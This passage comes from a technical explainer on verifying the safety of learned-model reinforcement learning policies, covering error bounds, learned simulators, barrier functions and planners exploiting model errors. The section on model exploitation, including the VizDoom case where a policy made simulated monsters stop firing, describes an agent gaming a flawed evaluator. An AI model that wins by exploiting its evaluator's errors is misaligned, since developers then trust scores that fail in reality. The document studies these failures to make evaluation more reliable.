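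The factor *S*² arises because the model has a probability for each of *S* next states after each of *SA* state-action pairs. Suppose we divide the braking vehicle's 13 m of distance into 10 cm cells and its 12 m/s of speed into 0.1 m/s cells. This gives 15,600 states, so with two actions *S*²*A* is about 490 million, before multiplying by 1/η² = 10,000 and the other factors. Halving the cell width in both dimensions makes *S*²*A* sixteen times larger, but testing a single policy still takes 18,400 episodes.

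The vehicle would need far less data than this worst case because it can move only to nearby cells and its brakes work the same way at every distance from the wall. A neural network can use such regularities by applying what it learned in one state to others. The model's accuracy then depends on the regularities being real, and the theorem no longer guarantees it, since the theorem covers only models that estimate each state separately.

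Even the theorem's guarantee is weaker than M. The model may be completely wrong in states that no policy visits with a probability above η/(2*SH*²). These states have little effect on the expected reward. However, keeping failures below one in a million requires a correspondingly small η, and the amounts of data needed for the model and for the policy test both grow as 1/η².

### Models that predict only what planning needs

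One way to reduce the cost is to ask less of the model. For choosing actions it may be enough that the model predicts the right rewards, even if its internal states resemble nothing in the environment. Researchers call such a model *value-equivalent*. For a policy π and a function *v* that assigns a value to each state, the model has to give the correct expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γ^(*k*−1)*r*ₖ₋₁ + γ^*k* *v*(*x*ₖ),

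where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *x*ₖ is the state after *k* steps under π, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if it gets this quantity right for every pair. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, fewer models qualify as the two sets grow, until only the true dynamics remain. Value equivalence therefore saves effort only by limiting which policies and purposes the model can serve.

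The best-known example is MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and plans by searching through a learned model. Training compares the model's predicted rewards, values and action choices with targets from recorded play and from the program's own search, but nothing directly checks the predicted next state. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that a low loss on a simplified version of this training objective implies that the model is close to value-equivalent.

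He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how closely the trained models match the real environments. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 agents on the Atari game Breakout. The real environments were available as software, so the researchers could compare the reward a model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned.

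The models' predictions for the policy that had collected the training data were very accurate one or two steps ahead, but the error grew steadily over the five to ten steps used in training. The models were therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the agent's own policy. He and colleagues then evaluated the models on every sequence of eight actions in the pole task and every sequence of four in the other two tasks. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

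They also saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Models were most accurate for the policy from their own stage. In the two control tasks, early models made large errors on the better policies the same agent learned later. This effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the test covered only five steps. When He and colleagues removed the learned preferences that normally guide MuZero's search towards familiar actions, planning failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout and worked only partly in the pole task.

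The experiments cover one algorithm in three small environments without randomness, and He and colleagues caution against extending the results to models with additional training objectives. Still, a value-equivalent model is a poor basis for M. An engineer cannot compare its internal states directly with real ones, and so can check only its predicted rewards. Wang and colleagues warn that the model may also have discarded facts that matter for safety. For instance, if a delivery robot's reward depends only on arrival time, nothing in training requires the model to represent how close the robot passes to people. Without that information, nobody can use the model to check a rule about keeping a distance.

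### Testing policies in a learned simulator

Even a model that is not accurate everywhere may be good enough to compare policies, which researchers usually check against real success rates.

The main comparison in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, described in the first section, used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded. To test unfamiliar scenes, the team then used an image editor to change the tablecloth, add a soft toy or introduce a new object for the robot to handle, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86. The simulator correctly predicted that new objects would reduce success the most and soft toys the least.

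The team also scored rankings by *mean maximum rank violation*. For each item, this measure finds the other items that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest real difference in success rate between it and any of them. It then averages these differences over all items. Zero means a perfect ranking, and the simulator scored 0.06 for the strongest policy. The policies the team compared on new objects all did badly, so they were hard to tell apart.

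Quevedo and colleagues found a more worrying pattern with their own world model, which they later renamed WorldGym. They used LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator, in place of reality, and had a vision-language model judge success from the generated video. The world model had trained partly on runs of a policy called OpenVLA. It underestimated that policy's success rate on all four sets of LIBERO tasks, in one case predicting 0.69 when the true rate was 0.91. When they added random noise to the policy's actions, the true rate fell to 0.09 at the lowest noise level, but the world model predicted 0.50.

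The world model still ranked the noisy policies correctly among themselves. However, it predicted an average success rate of 0.42 for the original policy over the four sets of tasks, below the 0.50 it predicted for the noisy version. In reality, the original succeeded about two-thirds of the time and the noisy version almost always failed. The margins of error are wide enough that this reversal could be chance. If it is real, a developer who used this simulator to choose between the two policies would pick the worse one.

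In 2026, several teams reported much closer agreement. Jeon and colleagues ran eight policies in their simulator for 30 seconds at a time, starting from the opening camera images of real trials in RoboArena, a public robot benchmark. The 4,186 runs took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. A vision-language model scored progress from 0 to 5. It was instructed to give partial credit for what the policy achieved before the video broke down, so that the policy would not be blamed if an object vanished from the generated video. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares six policies over 90 matched sessions each, but replays their recorded actions instead of running the policies in a closed loop. *PrimeSim* (2026) uses LIBERO as the reference and tests eight policies from the same 300 starting states.

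| Simulator | Policies | Compared with | How the policy ran | Correlation of success rates or scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* | Varied designs and tasks | Real robot | Closed loop | 0.88 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Real robots | Closed loop | 0.99 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | Real robots | Replayed actions | 0.98 |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 | LIBERO simulator | Closed loop | 0.99 |

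A high correlation does not mean that the predicted success rates are correct. A simulator that rated every policy 20 points too high would still have a correlation of 1. *PrimeSim*'s predictions were wrong by only 2.8 points on average, but a second world model in the same test underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points despite a correlation of 0.91. Overestimates are also common. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two world models overestimated success, especially for the weakest policies, so good and bad policies looked more alike. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces a similar bias to failed grasps that the baseline model showed as completed. Training on alternative actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

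Agreement also depends on which policies the researchers choose. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. The noisy policies in Quevedo and colleagues' experiment are an example of the first problem. Wang and colleagues add that a simulator provides weaker evidence when it is not independent of the policy under test. If the two learned from the same recordings, they may be wrong about the same situations.

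### Correcting the simulator with real trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) uses a small number of real trials to measure the simulator's bias. Its experiments used a conventional physics simulator, but the method needs only the simulator's scores, so it would work with a learned simulator too.

They draw *n* + *N* test situations at random, each consisting of an object and its position, and run the policy in a simulated copy of every one. They then choose *n* of the situations at random and run the policy there in reality as well. Let *F*ᵢ be the simulated score in situation *i* and *Y*ᵢ the real score, both between 0 and 1. If we number the *n* paired situations first, the estimate of the policy's average real score is

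μ̂ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (*Y*ᵢ − *F*ᵢ) + (1/(*n* + *N*)) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ⁺ᴺ *F*ᵢ.

The second term is the average simulated score, and the first corrects it by adding the average difference between the real and simulated scores in the paired trials. If the policy averages 0.60 in simulation and scores 0.12 higher on average in the real trials than in their paired simulations, the estimate is 0.72. The estimate is right on average no matter how biased the simulator is. Badithela and colleagues also compute a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials.

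The simulator's quality affects only the width of the interval. With many simulated runs, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences *Y*ᵢ − *F*ᵢ, so the method gives a narrower interval than real trials alone only if these differences vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the differences have variance 2(1 − ρ)σ², which is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5.

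The experiments fit this calculation. The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it on about 120 other objects, most of them toy kitchen items. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. For a more general policy with a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer. When the team left out that policy's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulations did not help.

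These correlations are lower than those in the table partly because they measure a harder kind of prediction. The table compares averages over many trials for policies of very different quality, while Badithela and colleagues' correction requires the simulator to predict which individual situations a single policy will handle well. A simulator can rank eight policies perfectly and still be of little use for this correction.

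An interval 0.16 wide is about ±0.08, far wider than the ±0.01 in the earlier calculation. Even if a 25% saving carried over to ±0.01, the engineer would need almost 14,000 real episodes. More simulation cannot remove this requirement, because the paired trials limit the precision. The engineer would also have to repeat the real trials for each new policy, because the same simulator can underestimate one policy and overestimate another.

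## How model error breaks a policy's safety proof

On a wet road, the braking policy from the first section causes a crash even though the proof about it is valid. The policy brakes fully when the vehicle is 13 m from the wall and moving at 12 m/s, and in the model the vehicle stops after 12 m. If full braking on the wet road slows the vehicle by only 4 m/s every second, it needs 144 / 8 = 18 m to stop. After 13 m the square of its speed is 144 − 2 × 4 × 13 = 40, so it hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s.

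The 1 m gap in the proof allows for a small model error. The vehicle stops in time at any deceleration above 144 / 26 ≈ 5.54 m/s², so the model could overestimate the braking deceleration by up to 0.46 m/s², but on the wet road it overestimates it by 2 m/s².

A single 0.1-second prediction is wrong by only 0.2 m/s in speed and 1 cm in position. But when the vehicle reaches the wall, 1.4 seconds after it starts braking, the model still predicts that it is 2 m away.

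### Models that predict probabilities

For an MDP, we can measure the model's one-step error by *total variation*, the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and its probability in reality. If the total variation is 0.001, a crash on the next step is at most 0.1 percentage points more likely in reality than in the model. Let ε be the largest total variation over all states when the policy chooses the action.

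Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, calculate how much probability the real and modelled loops still share after many steps. Two distributions with a total variation of ε share 1 − ε of their probability. At each further step, the loops keep at least 1 − ε of what they still shared, so after *H* steps they share at least (1 − ε)^*H*. If we treat failure as a state that a run cannot leave, every run that has failed by step *H* is in that state at step *H*. The real and modelled probabilities of failure therefore differ by at most

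1 − (1 − ε)^*H*.

With ε = 0.001 and *H* = 1,000, this is about 0.63. A policy with a certified risk of 0.1% in the model may therefore have a real risk of about 63%. For the drone models in the second section, 1,000 steps is only 20 seconds of flight.

Some systems are as bad as the bound allows. Suppose the model predicts that a machine always stays in its safe state, but the machine actually has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down at each step. The total variation between the model's prediction and the real behavior is exactly 0.001 per step, and the machine has a 63% chance of breaking down within 1,000 steps. Lobel and Parr use a two-state example of this kind to prove that their bound cannot be improved.

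To keep the difference below 0.1% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about one in a million. An engineer would have to repeat one action in one state about 3 million times without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the chance of failure there is below one in a million.

Many reinforcement learning problems have no fixed last step and instead discount a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, so that only about the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter much. The corresponding bound is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Let *V* be the policy's expected discounted reward in reality and *V̂* the same quantity in the model, with identical rewards between 0 and 1 per step. In its usual modern form, the lemma is

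|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). An error at one step can cost the agent all the reward after it, and there are about 1/(1 − γ) steps at which this can happen. Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof overestimates the damage, because it lets the model misplace the same probability again and again. Their tight version is

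|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ γε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)].

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step without a failure, with γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.001. A policy that never fails in the model has a value of 1,000 in the model. The usual form guarantees only that its real value is at least 1, which rules out almost nothing, while the tight form guarantees at least 500.

Kearns and Singh's original statement is much more demanding. For an MDP with *N* states, *T* steps and a total reward of at most *R*, it requires every transition probability to be correct to within about [η/(*NTR*)]², where η is the permitted error in the policy's value. For the braking vehicle, with 15,600 grid cells, 20 steps, a total reward of at most 1 and η = 0.01, each probability would have to be correct to about 10⁻¹⁵, ignoring a constant factor. Kearns and Singh wanted to prove that the data a learner needs grows only polynomially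 with the number of states, so the exact power did not matter.

### Models that predict a single next state

Total variation is useless for a model without randomness. If the model predicts a speed of 11.401 m/s and the real speed is 11.400 m/s, the two distributions don't overlap, so ε = 1 even though the error is only 0.001 m/s. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommend the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. When each distribution is a single state, this is the distance between the two states.

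Let δ be the largest one-step error of this kind, which is the bound in claim M. As before, *G*(*x*) = *g*(*x*, π(*x*)) is one step of the closed loop in the model, and *F*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, π(*x*)) is now one step of the real loop. The *Lipschitz constant* *L* of the loop *G* is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. Start both loops in the same state, and let *e*ₜ be the distance between them after *t* steps. The next step multiplies this distance by at most *L* and adds a new error of at most δ, so

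*e*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *L* *e*ₜ + δ.

Repeating this from *e*₀ = 0 gives, for *L* ≠ 1,

*e*_*H* ≤ δ(1 + *L* + … + *L*^(*H*−1)) = δ(*L*^*H* − 1)/(*L* − 1).

Researchers call this growth *compounding error*. The table gives the bound for δ = 0.01.

| Steps *H* | *L* = 0.9 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.0995 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 2 | 19 million |

When *L* is below 1, the loop shrinks old errors as new ones arrive, and the total error stays within δ/(1 − *L*) however long the run. When *L* is above 1, errors can grow at each step, so a model that is very accurate over 10 steps can be useless over 50. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason many practical methods run the model for only a few steps at a time.

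Asadi and colleagues proved the same formula for stochastic models under a fixed sequence of actions. They also showed that *L* can be the smaller of the model's constant and the real environment's, so only one of the two needs to be small.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function *B* has to satisfy *B*(*G*(*x*)) ≥ (1 − κ)*B*(*x*) at every state where *B* is non-negative. The real next state *F*(*x*) can lie up to δ away from *G*(*x*). If *B* changes by at most *L*_B per unit of distance, its real value can be lower than the predicted one by *L*_Bδ. For the condition to hold in reality, the engineer should therefore prove

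*B*(*G*(*x*)) ≥ (1 − κ)*B*(*x*) + *L*_Bδ

in the model. The extra term is the slack.

The vehicle's barrier, *B* = *d* − *v*²/12 − 0.5, stays constant while the vehicle brakes in the model, so it has no slack when *B* is zero. On the wet road, each metre of travel reduces *d* by a metre but *v*²/12 by only two-thirds of a metre, so *B* falls by a third of a metre. It starts at 0.5, becomes negative within 0.2 seconds and reaches −3.8 at the wall.

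To compare this with the formula, we count 1 m and 1 m/s as equal distances. At speeds up to 12 m/s, *B* changes by at most √5 ≈ 2.24 per unit of distance, and the one-step error is 0.2. The proof would therefore need a slack of about 0.45 at every step. The actual loss in the first step is 0.39.

A barrier with too little slack can still give a weaker guarantee. Many barriers push the system back towards the safe set when *B* is negative, and at some level this recovery balances the model error. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) proved that under small disturbances the system stays in a larger set, which grows with the disturbance. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives an explicit bound for continuous-time systems. If *B* recovers at a rate α, the real system stays where *B* ≥ −*L*_Bδ/α, where δ is now the error in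 the predicted rate of change. The system is still safe if every unsafe state lies outside this larger set. The braking vehicle cannot recover in this way, because it is already braking fully and cannot regain the distance it has lost.

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues also proved that the safety guarantee still holds for the original set if the disturbance shrinks to zero at the set's boundary. In continuous time, a system has to cross the boundary to leave the set, so the model's accuracy matters most there. Recordings of careful driving probably contain few states near the boundary.

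The same calculation works for MDPs. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) studies whether a system eventually reaches a target. One possible certificate is the expected number of steps to the target, which falls by 1 per step on average in the learned MDP. If this number is never above 1,000 and the total error in the transition probabilities is η, the error can raise the number's expected value after one step by at most 1,000η. If η is below 0.001, the number still falls on average in the real MDP, so the certificate holds there too.

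### How the policy changes the effect of an error

*L* is a property of the closed loop, so it depends on the policy as well as the model. Let *x* be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane. The model predicts *x*ₜ₊₁ = 1.1*x*ₜ + *a*ₜ, where *a*ₜ is the steering correction, but it omits a crosswind that adds 1 cm at every step. If the car replays a recorded sequence of corrections, *L* is 1.1, and after 50 steps its real and predicted positions are 11.6 m apart. If the policy steers back by *a*ₜ = −0.2*x*ₜ, *L* is 0.9, and the gap never reaches 10 cm.

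The steering policy also gives a barrier function enough slack. If the lane extends 1 m to each side, we can use *B*(*x*) = 1 − |*x*|. In the model, *B*(0.9*x*) = 0.9*B*(*x*) + 0.1, so with κ = 0.1 the slack is 0.1 everywhere. The crosswind requires only 0.01, so the proof would still hold if the error were ten times larger.

The multi-step tests in the previous section usually replay recorded actions, so for this car they would measure the 11.6 m error and make the model look far worse than it is for the steering policy. Such a test can also make a model look too good. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* illustrates this with an example from Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, using three models of how an output *y* responds to an input *u*.

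- Model 1 follows d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + 100*u*.
- Model 2 is the same except for two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each.
- Model 3 follows d*y*/d*t* = *y* + 100*u*.

Under a constant input, models 1 and 2 respond almost identically, while the output of model 3 grows without limit. When a policy sets the input to *u* = *r* − *y*, where *y* is the output and *r* is the desired output, models 1 and 3 become d*y*/d*t* = −101*y* + 100*r* and d*y*/d*t* = −99*y* + 100*r* and behave almost identically. Model 2 becomes unstable because each correction arrives too late. A policy that reacts one-fifth as strongly makes model 2 stable again.

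An engineer who learned model 1 from noisy recordings of a system that follows model 2 might never notice the lags. A proof that the stronger policy is stable would then hold for the model but not for the real system. Control engineers use a distance called the *ν-gap* to measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently two linear systems behave under feedback. It is 0.02 between models 1 and 3 and 0.89 between models 1 and 2. A controller with a large enough stability margin on a model also stabilises every system within a corresponding ν-gap of that model.

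In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks and observed how they steered a small, real racing car along a hallway and round a right-angled corner. The networks used distance readings from 21 laser beams. For seven of the 12 networks, the researchers proved that the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds in a model of the car, the hallway and the sensor. The sensor model left out reflections. When a shiny surface reflects a beam, the real sensor reports that nothing is there.

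Two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, produced the networks. The team then ran each network ten times in a real hallway with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with them uncovered.

| Networks with a safety proof | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained with DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five trained with TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

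All seven networks had a proof of the same property in the same model, but when the surfaces were uncovered, the missing reflections caused frequent failures only in the two trained with DDPG. Those two were safe in 2 of 20 runs, compared with 45 of 50 for the other five. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to be chance. The DDPG networks were more sensitive to their inputs. To complete their proofs, the verifier had to split the starting positions into intervals of 0.2 cm, while 0.5 cm was enough for the other five. Two networks without any proof were safe in eight of ten runs with the surfaces uncovered, so having a proof was a poor predictor of which networks would be safe.

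Feedback can compensate for model error only while the policy has control left to use. On the wet road, a policy that measures its speed perfectly and notices the poor braking at once still can't apply more than full braking.

### Where the error has to be small

The bounds above use the largest error in any state, but there is also an exact formula for the effect of model error on a policy's value. *V* and *V̂* are again the policy's real and modelled values, with identical rewards. As *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives,

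*V*(*x*₀) − *V̂*(*x*₀) = E[Σ γ^*t* *c*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)],

where the average is over the policy's runs in the real environment. The cost *c*(*x*, *a*) of an error is γ times the difference between the average *V̂* of the real next states and the average *V̂* of the predicted ones.

According to this formula, an error matters only in states the policy visits, and only if it changes the value of what comes next. If the braking model predicts the wrong colour for the wall, for example, that error has no effect. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) bases its analysis on the same property.

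Jamieson's reinforcement learning course at the University of Washington uses an equally exact version that averages over runs in the model and weights the errors by the real values. An engineer can't calculate it without already knowing the policy's real value, which is what the engineer is trying to determine. The version above requires only real runs of the policy and *V̂*, which the engineer can compute.

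A model's accuracy on its training data is averaged over the states in that data, but a new policy may visit those states in different proportions. Suppose a warehouse robot's model is perfect except on an oily patch of floor, where each step carries a 5% risk of a fall that the model omits. If the robot spent 1% of its recorded steps on the patch, the average error on the training data is 0.0005, which suggests a risk of about 5% over a 100-step journey. If a new policy takes a short cut with 50 steps on the patch, its real risk is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

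*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma, for a policy other than the one that collected the data. Its bound has one term for the model's error on that data and another for how far the two policies differ. The second term can be large even if the first is zero. Optimising a policy in the model can make the problem worse by steering it towards states where the model's errors make the policy look better than it is.

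### When the bounds are too pessimistic

Each of these bounds is tight for some system. The machine that breaks down reaches the probability bound exactly, and the car in the crosswind reaches the compounding-error bound. Asadi and colleagues proved that their bound is tight for linear models without randomness. The worst case is realistic when the error always pushes in the same dangerous direction, as on the wet road.

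The probability bound treats every wrong prediction as a missed irreversible failure. But an error adds no risk if the model predicts one safe state and the system enters another that is just as safe. An engineer who knows only that ε is 0.001 can't tell these two kinds of error apart, and has to either accept the 63% bound or find out more about the errors.

Errors in different directions partly cancel. Suppose *L* is 1 and the model is wrong by 1 cm at each step, to the left or right with equal probability. After 50 steps the bound is 50 cm, but the typical error is about 7 cm.

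How an engineer calculates *L* can loosen the bound far more. For the car in its lane, the model multiplies differences in *x* by 1.1 and the policy multiplies them by 0.2. A Lipschitz constant has no sign, so an engineer who bounds the model and policy separately has to add the two constants, which gives *L* ≤ 1.3. The bound after 50 steps is then about 16.6 km, although the real error stays below 10 cm. Bounding the closed loop as a whole gives the correct value of 0.9.

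Two recent methods for computing safety margins trade tightness for generality. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that its general bound can be too conservative over long predictions or when the model's parameters have large errors. An engineer can tighten the bound if the closed loop is known to shrink differences between trajectories. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) can calculate the exact margin when the barrier is linear. For more complex barriers, it uses Lipschitz constants, which are simpler but more conservative.

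The classical approach assigns a *gain* to the policy, the model and the model error. A gain is the largest factor by which a component can amplify a signal. If the product of the gains around every feedback path is small enough, all signals stay bounded. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* warns that this test can be very conservative because it ignores any known structure in the error. For neural-network policies, a verifier can replace some of these crude constants.

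Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, kept a bound on the model error but replaced the policy's gain with the range of outputs that a network verifier computes for a given range of inputs. They then looked for ranges of states, actions and errors such that values starting inside them are still inside after one pass through the control loop. Such ranges prove that the real system always stays within bounds, if the bound on the model error holds. In a test on a pole balanced on a cart, this method certified about five times as much robustness as the method based on Lipschitz constants.

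## How planning and attackers find the model's errors

The warehouse robot in the previous section took a shortcut across an oily patch where its model left out the risk of a fall. A planner makes such mistakes more likely because it compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted result. A plan can rank first either because it is good or because the model overrates it.

### Why the model overrates the chosen plan

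Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, each really worth 100 points. The model's scoring errors are random and independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 132, so the model overrates the chosen plan by about 32 points. The overestimate is about 15 points with ten plans and 49 with a million, so a more thorough search increases it. If a plan needs 120 points to count as safe, none of the 1,000 qualifies, but about 23 appear to, and the planner picks one of them. Real plans often share steps and therefore errors, which makes the effect smaller.

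The planner loses more when the model is much less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose 990 plans follow familiar routes and are worth 100 points each, and the model's scores for them have errors with a standard deviation of 1. Another ten plans follow unfamiliar routes and are worth only 80 points each, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 20. Averaged over all 1,000 plans, the scores are off by less than 1 point. But the highest score among the familiar plans is about 103, and there is a 73% chance that at least one unfamiliar plan scores higher. When that happens, the planner picks a plan that is worth 20 points less than the familiar ones and is overrated by more than 20 points.

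*Model exploitation* occurs when optimising a policy against a model makes the policy rely on the model's mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) call a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, they prove that some opportunity for exploitation almost always exists. Their proof covers MDPs with finitely many states and actions, and policies whose action probabilities can vary continuously.

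Except in trivial cases where all policies are equally good, the model ranks every pair of such policies correctly only if, from each policy, the direction of adjustment that raises the modelled value fastest is also the one that raises the real value fastest. If the two directions differ anywhere, some small adjustment raises the modelled value while lowering the real one, so the model ranks the policies before and after it in the wrong order. If they never differ, the model ranks every pair correctly. The same holds even if we consider only policies that are close to the best.

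Many of these wrong rankings are too small to matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also ask when the model can prefer one policy by more than η while reality prefers the other by more than η. For that to happen, the model must misjudge at least one of the two values by more than η, which the tight simulation lemma rules out if the horizon is short enough. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a total variation of at most ε, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) can be as long as

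[(1 + η) + √((1 − η)² + 4η/ε)] / 2,

or roughly √(η/ε). For ε = 0.001 and η = 1, this is about 33 steps. Planning ten times as far requires a model about 100 times as accurate.

### An agent that stopped its enemies from shooting

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used VizDoom, a version of the game Doom for AI research. The player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a network to predict the next image, in compressed form, and whether the player dies. They then trained a small policy entirely inside this model.

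In early experiments, the policy moved in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing at all in some games and made fireballs disappear as they formed in others. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the policy could read the model's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find. They add that policies that exploit the model this way usually fail in the real environment because they visit states far from the training data.

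To remedy this, they made the model more random. The model predicts a probability distribution for the next image, and a setting called *temperature* controls how widely it samples from that distribution. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each policy in 100 real games. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Temperature in training | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
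|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the policy did. The policy survived almost to the limit in the model, so P, the claim that it is safe there, was nearly true. In the real game, the policy did no better than random actions. A developer who chose among the five policies by their scores in the model would have picked the one that did worst in the real game.

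Raising the temperature worked because the model had learned that fireballs were possible but sampled them too rarely. A higher temperature can't add a hazard that the model never learned. Too much randomness also made the game too hard to learn from, and Ha and Schmidhuber needed scores from the real game to find the best temperature.

### Remedies and what they assume

A *short rollout* is a brief simulated run that starts from a state the real system has visited. It limits how far errors can compound and how far a plan can move from the data. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that the likely reasons were its short horizon and its replanning at every step. The method assumes that any harm shows up within the rollout, or that a separate estimate of later rewards accounts for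 it. For the braking vehicle, a half-second rollout that starts 13 m from the wall contains no crash even if the vehicle doesn't brake.

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained separately for the same task. If the planner averages five models whose errors are independent, the standard deviation of 10 in the first example falls to about 4.5, and the overrating falls from 32 points to 14. The overrating stays at 32 points if all five models make the same mistakes. Engineers also use disagreement between the models as a sign of missing data, but models that learned from the same data can agree and still be wrong.

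*Pessimism* turns that uncertainty into a penalty. Wang and colleagues describe a method called MOPO that penalises uncertain predictions during planning. MOReL, another method from 2020, treats a very uncertain transition as the end of the run, so a plan gains nothing by including one. In the example with ten unfamiliar plans, if the planner subtracts twice the standard deviation of each score's error from that score, the chance that it picks an unfamiliar plan falls from 73% to about 1%.

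This works only if the uncertainty estimate is right. If the planner treats the unfamiliar scores as being as accurate as the familiar ones, it subtracts the same 2 points from every plan and the chance stays at 73%. Wang and colleagues cite a study of a method called COMBO in which unreliable uncertainty estimates impaired performance. Even with a correct estimate, if one of the unfamiliar plans were really worth 130 points, the penalty would usually make the planner reject it, and the agent would never collect the data that could show how good it was. A penalty on uncertain rewards also cannot protect against a hazard that the reward leaves out.

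A planner can also fall back on a policy that does not search the model. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) trains a cautious policy alongside the planner. The agent carries out the planned action only if its estimated reward is at least as high as that of the policy's action and its estimated safety cost is no higher. They report almost no safety violations on a range of simulated tasks. But the estimates of long-term reward and cost are themselves learned, so errors in them can still lead the agent to carry out a bad plan.

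To check whether a remedy worked, an engineer should compare predicted and actual results for the plans the agent carries out, as *Dream-MPC* does. Wang and colleagues warn that predictions that are well calibrated on average may not be for the plans a planner selects.

### Where a video model goes wrong

Most of these remedies depend on knowing where the model is unreliable. Hansen and Wang (2026) studied this in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, using a 350-million-parameter video model that largely follows the design of Dreamer 4. They trained it on 200 simulated tasks, ranging from robot arms to Atari games. They define *hallucination* as a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what happens, and they found three forms of it.

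- The encoder misreads the scene. Shown an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- The model ignores the action, so its prediction barely changes when the researchers substitute a different one.
- The rollout takes an impossible turn. In the game Pong, for example, the ball jumps back into play after a point.

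Hansen and Wang argue that too little training data near the state and action in question causes all three. They developed three warning signals that do not require knowing the true outcome. The first decodes the predicted latent into an image, encodes that image, and measures how far the result is from the predicted latent. The second measures how much the prediction still changes in the later stages of generating it. The third generates the prediction several times from different random noise and measures the spread. They divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise all three signals.

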